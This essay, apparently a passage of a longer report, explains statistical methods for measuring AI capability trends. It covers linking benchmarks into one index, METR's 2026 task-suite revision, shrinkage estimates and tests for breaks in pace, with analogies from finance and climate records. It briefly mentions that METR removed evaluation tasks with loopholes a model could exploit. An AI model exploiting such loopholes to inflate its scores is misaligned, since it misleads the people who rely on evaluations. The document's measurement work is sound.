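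Two benchmarks can also be at different stages on the same date. In early 2025, GPQA Diamond was close to saturation, and METR found that the best models did about as well on its long questions as on its short ones, which made their horizons unreliable. OSWorld was still at an early stage, with horizons of around two minutes. Ending the comparison before either benchmark saturates reduces the ceiling effect, but the slopes still cover different ranges of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes. If the same is true in other fields, a field with short horizons could have more doublings than software in the same year without a larger gain in ability. Comparing the two fields over the same range of task lengths would address this, but the dates would no longer match.

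Finally, the common window may cover an unusual period. Most current benchmarks overlap only after September 2024, when the ECI frontier began to rise more than twice as fast as before, according to Epoch AI. If ten benchmarks all show fast progress in that period, they are good evidence that progress was fast then, but they can't show whether that pace is normal. Some benchmarks that start earlier still don't go back far enough. WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch AI's study of acceleration with no sign of a speed-up, but it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI had little chance of detecting one. In northern Europe, Hannaford and colleagues found upward trends in river flow after 1960 that did not appear over the longer records. A window limited to the later decades would have shown the same rise at many gauges, because a natural fluctuation in the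 Atlantic climate affected the whole region.

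## Can old and new benchmarks be joined into one longer series?

Trimming every benchmark to a common time window discards most of the older scores. An analyst can keep them by linking old and new benchmarks, using models tested on both to place the scores on one scale. The accuracy of those shared models' scores limits the accuracy of the longer series.

### Linking two benchmarks

Suppose six models come out at six-month intervals. The first four take an old benchmark and the last four take a new, harder one, so models 3 and 4 take both.

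| Model | Old benchmark | Log-odds | New benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −2 | | |
| 2 | 27% | −1 | | |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 12% | −2 |
| 4 | 73% | 1 | 18% | −1.5 |
| 5 | | | 27% | −1 |
| 6 | | | 38% | −0.5 |

Between models 3 and 4, log-odds rise by 1 on the old benchmark and by 0.5 on the new one, so a unit on the new benchmark is worth two on the old. The line through the two shared models is

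old = 2 × new + 4

This puts model 5 at 2 and model 6 at 3 on the old scale. The joined series rises steadily by 2 units a year.

An error in the shift (the 4) creates a false jump. Suppose the testers ran models 3 and 4 on the new benchmark with a poor set-up, which lowered both results by 0.25 in log-odds and gave them scores of about 10% and 15%. The shift becomes 4.5, and models 5 and 6 move up to 2.5 and 3.5. The series now rises by 1.5 instead of 1 between models 4 and 5, which adds three months of progress that never happened.

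An error in the multiplier (the 2) makes the slope of the joined series wrong. If model 4 scores 17% instead of 18% (log-odds of −1.6) and the other scores stay the same, the multiplier becomes 2.5 and the shift becomes 5. Models 5 and 6 are then placed at 2.5 and 3.75, so the gain between them is 25% too large, as is every later gain on the new benchmark. The error in model 4's score is only 1.4 percentage points before rounding, and the standard error at that level on a test of 200 independent questions is 2.7 points, so two shared models of similar ability can't determine the multiplier precisely.

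The multiplier can be estimated most precisely when the shared models differ widely in ability. It comes from the slope of a fitted line, so its standard error follows the earlier formula, with ability in place of release date. Running model 2 on the new benchmark would double the range of ability among the shared models, which would halve the standard error if model 2's score were as precise as the others. The improvement would be smaller than that because model 2 would score only about 8%, where log-odds are noisier.

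### The Rosetta Stone model

The statistical model behind the ECI links dozens of benchmarks at once. It predicts a score of σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) from a model's capability C_m and a benchmark's difficulty D_b and steepness α_b. Taking log-odds removes the σ. If L_A and L_B are a model's log-odds on benchmarks A and B, then eliminating its capability gives

L_A = (α_A/α_B) L_B + α_A(D_B − D_A)

In the two-benchmark example, the old benchmark has a steepness of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the new one has a steepness of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4. The ratio of the steepnesses is the multiplier, and the gap in difficulty determines the shift.

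Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The fit uses percentages directly, so it can include scores of 0% and 100%.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by 10 while dividing every steepness by 10. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI sets the same two models 20 points apart, so the paper's frontier trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year.

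As Epoch AI notes, the two models with fixed scores have no intervals. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, so an error in the estimated gap between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If GPT-5's true lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 10% larger than estimated, a slope of 14 points a year should be about 12.7. Slopes for other periods would change by about the same proportion, so comparing two periods is safer than relying on either slope alone.

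### Where the links are thin

If no chain of shared models connects the early benchmarks to the late ones, the scores can't show how far apart the two groups are. Ho and colleagues' method would still return an answer, because its penalty favours small values, but the penalty would determine the distance between the groups. The current ECI uses a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity, so a missing link should produce very wide intervals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates its report on the change to 4 November 2026.

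Links between benchmarks are sparsest before 2023, and the standard ECI leaves those years out. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader called this omission a mistake, arguing that joining the index to older, saturated benchmarks would show whether the same method could extend the index after the current benchmarks saturate.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later extended the series by accepting pre-2023 models with as few as three scores. It went back only to December 2021, because just two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified. The extra data hardly changed the models' ranking, and the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd.

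The slope can be imprecise even when the ranking is stable. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scored 104.0 in the extended index, with an interval from 82 to 110. A straight line from Gopher to GPT-4 rises 17 points a year. It would rise 34 points a year if Gopher's score were 82, and 13 if it were 110.

Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks. The curve is nearly flat at such scores, so Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, it would also overestimate the capability of the first models to do fairly well on them, and the latest part of the trend would be too steep until more good scores were available.

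Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The weakest models' scores have changed most. LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, scored 91.4 in the extended index and 96.0 in the standard data of September 2026, while GPT-4's score changed only from 125.8 to 126.2. Analysts should therefore take all their scores from one version of the index.

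Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to compute its AECI, but Anthropic's internal benchmarks are only sparsely connected to the public results, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable.

Splitting capability into several skills requires more data. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places people and AI models on the same scales. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single number can't reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four skills instead. But only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and the four-skill version needed assumptions about ordering to settle on one answer.

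### How well the joint scale holds up

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different choices:

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out a random share of the benchmarks, 100 times | Median slope of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| Fix the scale with a different benchmark | Very small changes in estimated capabilities |
| Change how many benchmarks a model must have taken | Similar capabilities, but more outliers when the requirement is looser |
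| Replace the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Almost the same accuracy in cross-validation |
| Add about 100 scores from before 2023 | Slope of 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46) |

Only the last change makes much difference. The difference might mean that progress was slower before 2023, or that the older models are rated too high because the early links are sparse. In the longer series, GPT-4 is 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 1.0 above GPT-4, although many users found the first step more impressive. To explain this mismatch, Ho and colleagues suggest that the second step felt gradual because more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the early estimates are especially unreliable.

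They also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for particular tests. They compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported results with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or between two and three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (average p = 0.22), so the test doesn't show inflation, though it can't rule out a small amount.

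The checks are more reassuring about individual benchmarks than about the scale itself. Each version fits every benchmark with a curve of the same shape, varying only its position and steepness. If newer benchmarks tended to have differently shaped curves, leaving some out at random would not reveal the problem. Using overall scores also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any questions or answers.

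### METR's revision of January 2026

METR joined old and new results more simply when it enlarged its task suite for Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition, the human time estimate or both for another 53. That left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the 228 in the new suite. The removed or revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit.

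METR joined results from its old and new task suites without estimating a multiplier or a shift, because both suites measure difficulty in human working time. It re-ran 14 models on the new suite and built a hybrid series from those results and the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

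The changes at the endpoints explain how both results can hold. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 0.15 doublings longer under the new suite, and GPT-2's is the same by construction. This raises the growth between them by only about 0.02 doublings a year over more than six years. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon 0.63 doublings shorter under the new suite, so growth from there to Opus 4.5 increased by almost 0.8 doublings over 2.7 years, or 0.29 a year.

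Joining the two series may also create a bend in the trend. GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-3.5's stayed at its old value, so the hybrid series shows less growth between those two models than the original did, and more afterwards. METR noticed that the hybrid trend was slightly less linear. Re-running GPT-3.5 would show whether its horizon should fall too. The old values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 matter less, since both models failed every task longer than a minute and would gain little from new tasks of that kind.

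The shorter recent doubling time means about 26% more doublings a year, measured on largely the same AI models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A doubling time therefore describes progress on a particular mix of tasks, and another reasonable suite of tasks could give a noticeably different pace for the same models.

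METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone shortens from 113 days to 102, though some of the difference is random variation between runs. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran with both systems had nearly identical horizons. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the revision.

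Some readers took the revision as evidence of faster AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reported that METR's estimates of the pace of progress had risen sharply, comparing the old seven-month doubling time with the trend since 2024. That comparison changes the starting date as well as the tasks. The pace rises from 1.9 doublings a year on the original suite since 2019 to 4.1 on the enlarged suite since 2024, and the later start accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 110 days, a pace the original suite already showed for models since 2024.

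### Pulling noisy slopes toward the average

An analyst can also leave the scores on separate scales and share information only between the slopes, provided these have a common unit such as doublings per year. A multilevel model treats the true slopes as draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a benchmark has a fitted slope b and a standard error SE, its improved estimate is

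wb + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Take an average slope of 3 doublings a year, a τ of 0.6, and the standard errors from the earlier comparison of window lengths. A fitted slope of 5 then changes as follows:

| Length of history | Standard error | Weight on the benchmark's own slope | Improved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 0.23 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 3 years | 0.13 | 0.96 | 4.9 |

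The one-year slope moves halfway to the average, because chance could easily have made it that high. Its typical error falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The three-year slope hardly moves. In a real analysis, μ and τ are also unknown, so the multilevel model estimates them along with the slopes. With only a few benchmarks, τ is very uncertain, and so is how far each slope should move toward the average.

This method assumes the benchmarks are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect faster progress on one than on another. Benchmark histories probably violate this assumption, since rapid progress ends a history early. Short histories then have steeper true slopes as well as larger errors, so the method pulls their slopes down too far. Letting the mean depend on the subject and the length of the history would reduce this bias. The slopes should also cover similar dates.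 Otherwise, the method averages slopes from before and after the arrival of reasoning models as if they differed only by chance.

The UK AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a framework for such analyses that applies multilevel models to AI test results. The current ECI already pools one parameter across benchmarks, their steepness. The estimated steepness of a new benchmark with few scores starts near the typical value and moves away from it as more scores come in. This guards against extreme multipliers like the false 2.5 in the two-benchmark example.

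### Using a long history to inform a short one

Investors often have 20 years of returns for one asset and five for another. Robert Stambaugh (1997), in *Analyzing investments whose histories differ in length*, showed how to use all the data instead of cutting both records to five years. The basic estimate for the short series is

long-run average = short series' average + β × (long series' full average − long series' average in the shared period)

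The coefficient β comes from regressing the short series on the long one during the shared period. Suppose a new fund returned 12% a year over five years while the market returned 10%, but the market's 20-year average is 7%. With a β of 0.8, the fund's estimated long-run return is 12 + 0.8 × (7 − 10), or 9.6%. The market did unusually well in those five years, so the fund's 12% probably overstates its long-run return.

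The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the two series. If the shared period is a fraction f of the long history and β is known, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ²(1 − f)

When the shared period is a third of the history, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the standard error by about a quarter, but one of 0.5 cuts it by only 9%. Stambaugh also allowed for uncertainty in the estimated quantities, which matters when the shared period is short.

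The same adjustment could estimate how fast a benchmark would have risen before it existed. Lyptus Research's cyber results offer a rough test because they include a measured slope since 2019. Cyber horizons grew by 2.1 doublings a year from 2024. On METR's enlarged suite, software horizons grew by 4.1 doublings a year from 2024 and 1.9 from 2019. With a β of 1, the formula gives −0.2 doublings a year for cyber since 2019, which would mean that AI had been getting worse at cyber tasks. A β of 0.5 gives 1.0. Lyptus measured 1.2, which the formula gives when β is about 0.4.

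The method can work if the estimate of β is accurate, but a short benchmark history gives little information about β. Two years of quarterly scores provide only seven gains. Successive gains also aren't independent, because a score that is too high inflates one gain and reduces the next. Stambaugh's formulas for returns would need adjusting for this dependence.

The main assumption is that the two series were related in the same way before the shorter one began as they were afterward. For benchmarks, this means the starting date can't depend on unseen earlier progress, except through what the longer series shows. If designers build a benchmark just as AI starts to improve in its field, the method will tend to overestimate the earlier pace.

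### What climate scientists do with broken records

Weather stations also open and close at different times. One way to combine their records is to subtract each station's average over a shared base period, such as 1961 to 1990, and then average the differences across stations. This keeps warm and cold places from distorting the trend as stations open and close, but it excludes stations with too few readings in the base period.

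The first-difference method takes each station's change from one year to the next, averages the changes over the stations that were open in both years, and adds up the averages. It needs no base period, so it can use short records, but errors accumulate. An unusually cold first reading makes the next change too large, and nothing later in that station's record cancels that error.

Joining benchmarks in a chain, each overlapping only with the next, has the same weakness. If four links each have an independent error of 0.3 doublings, the typical error from one end to the other is 0.6. If all four errors are in the same direction, perhaps because testers always run old models with a poor set-up, they total 1.2. Over four years, that adds 0.3 doublings a year to the slope. A set of models tested on every benchmark would act like a base period and keep the errors from building up. Even then, benchmarks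 are harder to combine than thermometer readings because their scores have no common unit like degrees.

### Re-running old models

Re-running old models on a new benchmark replaces some of these assumptions with measurements. For example, re-running GPT-3.5 would directly test the weakest part of METR's hybrid series. But METR would have to adapt its software to an old model and pay for a full evaluation.

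A re-run isn't a perfect link either, since the old model may perform differently in a new test set-up. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher with Vivaria than with Inspect on the same tasks. If testers adapt their set-up to the newest models, re-runs will understate the older models' capabilities and create a false jump like the one in the two-benchmark example.

With a limited budget, an analyst should choose models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both benchmarks and differ as much as possible in ability. Testing a much weaker model would cost nearly as much and add little, because it would fail almost everything on the new benchmark. Models can also be withdrawn before anyone tests them on the new benchmark. METR ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before those models were withdrawn. If it had waited, it could not have used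 either one to link the old and new tasks. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model with downloadable weights can run it on future benchmarks. These models have often trailed the best closed models, but they are still useful for linking benchmarks, which requires models that span a range of ability, including ones that never held a record.

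## How can a real change of pace be told from noise?

If a series is long enough, an analyst can test whether progress has sped up or slowed down. The slopes before and after any date will differ a little because the scores contain errors, so the analyst has to check whether they differ by more than those errors would explain.

### One line or two?

The standard method, the Chow test, compares a single straight line through all the models with two separate lines, one for models released before a chosen date and one for the rest. Two lines always fit at least as well, because they have four coefficients (two levels and two slopes) instead of two. The test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

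F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the same sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the variance of the remaining scatter. If the pace never changed, F is typically around 1.

The 18 record-setting models on the ECI from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 can be split at o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. Fitting one line to all 18 gives S₁ = 166.7, and fitting a separate line to each group gives S₂ = 19.3, so F is (147.4/2) / (19.3/14), or about 53. Chance would produce an F above 3.7 only 5% of the time. Correlated errors can look like a bend and make F too large, but they would have to be extreme to explain a value of 53. The ECI frontier almost certainly didn't follow one steady line, although either a sudden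 jump or a steeper slope could produce a large F.

The shorter or noisier a series is, the larger a change must be to be detectable. Suppose that quarterly time horizons scatter around their trend by 0.34 doublings, as in the earlier example, and that the analyst knows the date of the possible change. With five models covering a year on each side of that date, the two slopes must differ by about 1.5 doublings a year for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The test would miss a true increase from 3.0 to 4.5 doublings a year about half the time. With two years of models on each side, a difference of 0.5 doublings a year is enough. Finding no change in a short series is therefore weak evidence that the pace was constant.

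### The "pause" in global warming

The usual thresholds assume that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. That wasn't so for the slowdown in global warming known as the "hiatus" or "pause", which climate scientists have argued over at length. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that the warming trend for 1998 to 2012 was only about a third to a half of the trend for 1951 to 2012, according to IEAGHG's *Has Global Warming Slowed Over the Last Decade or Not?* (2017). The year 1998 was exceptionally hot, which lowers the slope of any trend line starting there.

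*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) examined a similar claim, that global warming paused from 2001 to 2014. In HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, the trend was 0.0172°C a year from 1972 to 2000 and 0.0030°C a year during the supposed pause. Individual years scatter around the trend by about 0.10°C, which gives a 14-year slope a standard error of 0.0068°C a year. The slope for 2001 to 2014 was 2.1 standard errors below the earlier trend. If that trend had continued, the chance of a slope that low in a 14-year period picked at random would be under 2%.

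But people had picked this period because it was slow. To allow for that, Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 43 years, each with a constant trend and the same amount of random scatter. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year stretch was as slow as the pause. GISTEMP, a record that fills in missing Arctic data, showed faster warming over the same years, and the figure was 73%. For a slightly different period, 2000 to 2012, it was 96%, so a series without such a slow stretch would have been unusual. Even these percentages are too low, because people had also chosen the length of 14 years after seeing the data.

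Analysts can use a statistical method to find the dates at which a trend changed, instead of picking a period by eye. *Change points of global temperature* (2015) applied such a method to four temperature records and found that three changes were enough to describe each one, with none since about 1970. Rahmstorf and colleagues added data up to 2016 and still found no recent change, even though 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a heat record in most datasets.

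An analyst who notices a run of strong AI releases and starts a new trend line at the first of them has chosen the date because of the scores, so a chance run of high scores can look like a faster trend. A date chosen for an outside reason, such as the release of the first reasoning models, is safer, provided that the analyst would have chosen it without seeing the scores.

### The cost of searching for a date

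An analyst with no date in mind can calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest value, but testing more dates makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates use most of the same data, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%.

In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large the highest F has to be to be significant. In a long series where two coefficients can change, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 for a single date to about 5.9 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the series. His thresholds don't strictly apply to trend lines or very short series, so for benchmark histories it is better to simulate many series with a constant pace, search each one the same way, and count how often the highest F exceeds the observed one.

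*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this approach. It measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposes experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate AI agent, the same one each time, writes and runs the code. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that matches the best human expert's score with half the computing time. The trend includes 17 of the 20 models tested, those that were at the frontier when they came out.

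The F statistic peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated series had a peak that high. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how long the model took to reach them. Its F statistic peaked on the same date, at 7.2. The p-value would have been about 0.008 if they had chosen that date in advance, but it was 0.12 after allowing for the search across dates, so they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

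The same experimental runs show a clear acceleration in the compute multiplier but no significant one in the models' final results. This is probably because scores improve more slowly as a run goes on. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 of 40 hours, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time, which gives it a multiplier of 2. The break in the compute multiplier may be real, but it doesn't show that final results began to improve faster.

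Searching for the break date also makes the new slope less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn's bootstrap re-estimated the break date in every round. The break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of rounds and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. In most of the rest, it fell on other nearby releases.

| Treatment of the break date | 95% interval for the recent doubling time | Same interval in doublings per year |
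|---|---|---|
| Chosen again in each round | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 2.4 to 7.1 |
| Fixed at 11 December 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 months | 2.5 to 5.2 |

Fixing the date of the break makes the interval for the slope about 40% narrower, mostly by removing the fastest estimates. A line that starts at GPT-5.4 tends to be steeper because that model had a lower multiplier than GPT-5.2. The break is fairly robust, since 82% of rounds still had a break that was significant at the 5% level when the researchers left out the two newest models.

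### Two analyses that found a break in April 2024

Another approach is to flag an acceleration when the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a fixed ratio. Ho and colleagues tested such a rule on artificial data before applying it to real models. In a typical simulation, 600 models came out over ten years, and capability rose by 0.55 units a year until 2027, when the pace doubled. Each model was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone, fitted a trend with one break to the frontier models, and compared the two slopes.

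With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half that level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

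At that rate, most alarms could be false. If one in five periods contains a real acceleration and the method detects all of them, checking 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it only to identify periods that deserve a closer look.

On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. The threshold is arbitrary, so 1.95 is almost as strong evidence as 2.05 would be. Neither would be conclusive, given the method's false alarms.

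Epoch AI found nearly the same break in its index, using 17 frontier models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected line segments and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two analyses that found a break in April both draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

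Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that combine the size of the errors with a penalty for each coefficient. Lower values are better. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. These figures include the break date as one ordinary coefficient, although searching 5,000 dates gives the bent line more freedom to fit the data than that. If the date counted as three coefficients, the bent line would still have the better AIC, by 1.2 points, but the straight line would have the better BIC, by 2.3. The evidence for a bend in this dataset was therefore moderate at best.

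### Testing curves by their forecasts

A curve that bends to follow noise will fit past scores well but predict later ones badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted later scores on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Another consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third could bend once if the data justified it. The other five allowed progress to speed up smoothly:

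- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI also prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version used record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from three leading developers. The other two had a value for every day. One of these used the best score so far, and the other interpolated in a straight line between successive records. Interpolating prevents a period with many releases from looking like one of faster progress.

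Epoch AI then tested the curves as if it were a forecaster learning of new models one at a time. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

| Measure | First forecast used data up to | Curve with the best forecasts |
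|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | One straight line |

The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. Epoch AI tested the rankings by leaving out single models or short blocks of days and checking whether another curve ranked first. On each of the three measures that sped up, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. The study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but it can't show whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing.

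WeirdML has only one year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too short a period to reveal an acceleration. Epoch AI also suggests that progress on the benchmark might really have stayed steady, because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions.

Testing forecasts guards against overfitting better than checking how closely a model fits past data, but this test had limits. The forecasts overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Epoch AI also defined the split between reasoning and other models in 2026, after it knew how both groups had performed. The split may not identify what caused a change of pace, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at about the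 same time.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Epoch AI's separate lines differ in both level and slope, and the difference in slope affects a forecast more the further ahead it looks. The 4.7-point jump for reasoning models raises every later ECI score by the same amount. An increase in slope from 6 to 14 points a year adds 16 points after two years and 32 after four.

Global temperature records show how a jump in level can be mistaken for a change in trend. A line fitted to the HadCRUT4 record with a break in 2001 seems to show much slower warming afterwards, but part of the effect comes from letting the line jump at the break. A Chow test, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope, gives a p-value of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for a record from the US agency NOAA, before any penalty for choosing the break date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the two segments to meet, none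 of five temperature records showed a change in trend, even at the 80% confidence level. They suspected that a sudden jump in the underlying temperature was physically unrealistic. AI capability, however, can plausibly jump, because one new training method can improve many models within months.

The next table compares several ways of fitting the same 18 record-setting ECI models.

| Fit | Sum of squared errors |
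|---|---|
| One straight line | 167 |
| Jump at o1-mini, same slope before and after | 133 |
| Bend at o1-mini, no jump | 91 |
| Bend at the best date (late February 2024), no jump | 31 |
| Jump and change of slope at o1-mini | 19 |

A trend line that breaks at o1-mini's release in September 2024 needs both a jump and a change of slope to fit the data. If the line can't jump, the best fit bends more than six months earlier, because Epoch AI's steep line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets its shallower line for other models in February 2024. A continuous line fitted to a series that jumped in September will therefore tend to bend too early, which may explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the break in April.

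There is another possible explanation, which is that progress did speed up in early 2024. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from ten models and depends heavily on the first, GPT-4. The best score rose by only 0.3 points in the 50 weeks between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Over the following year, non-reasoning models improved much faster:

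| Non-reasoning models included | Slope (points per year) | Jump at o1-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| The last nine, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 10.8 | 4.9 |

Removing GPT-4 hardly changes the jump, but it makes the later slope of 14 points a year only about 30% steeper than the earlier one, instead of more than twice as steep. GPT-4 belongs in the data, and Epoch AI's extended series gives some support for a slow earlier pace, with the best score rising by about 7 points in the year before GPT-4. But that rise is uncertain because GPT-3.5, at the start of that year, has a 90% interval of 104 to 122. The jump is therefore better established than the size of the change in slope.

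### Which curve?

Straight lines on these scales imply that time horizons grow exponentially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption by estimating the difficulty of METR's tasks and the abilities of the models together, with four possible curves for how ability changes over time. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts for the 50% horizon:

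| Curve for ability | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | Average forecast for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

METR suggested in a reply to the essay that some of the curves would fit the earliest models badly. The essay's author then refitted all four curves to the full history, and they still fit about equally well. Including the early models put a visible kink in the data, which none of the smooth curves followed closely. The author didn't try a line with a break.

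The near-tie also reflects how the essay compared the curves. Its main score estimates how well a curve predicts results left out of the fit. Each model has results on many tasks, so whichever curve is used, the remaining results still give plenty of information about a model's ability when one is left out. Predicting the results of models that don't exist yet is a much harder test of a curve's shape, and Epoch AI did find a difference between the curves when it forecast later models' results on METR's data.

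Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a plateau was just as plausible as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fit their curve by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on a 5-minute horizon, so the S-curve mainly describes the last few models. The newest of these was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, with a horizon of 162 minutes.

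Later scores contradict this first curve. An S-curve of this type is at half its maximum when growth starts to slow. Here that happens in mid-2025, when METR's best horizons were around 100 minutes, so the curve levels off at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite, though the lower end of its interval was 109 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours on the enlarged suite, and the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the enlarged suite than on the original. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about 5 hours.

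Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which a horizon is the product of a base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Base capability began to level off in November 2024, and the model projected that the reasoning boost would begin to level off on 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

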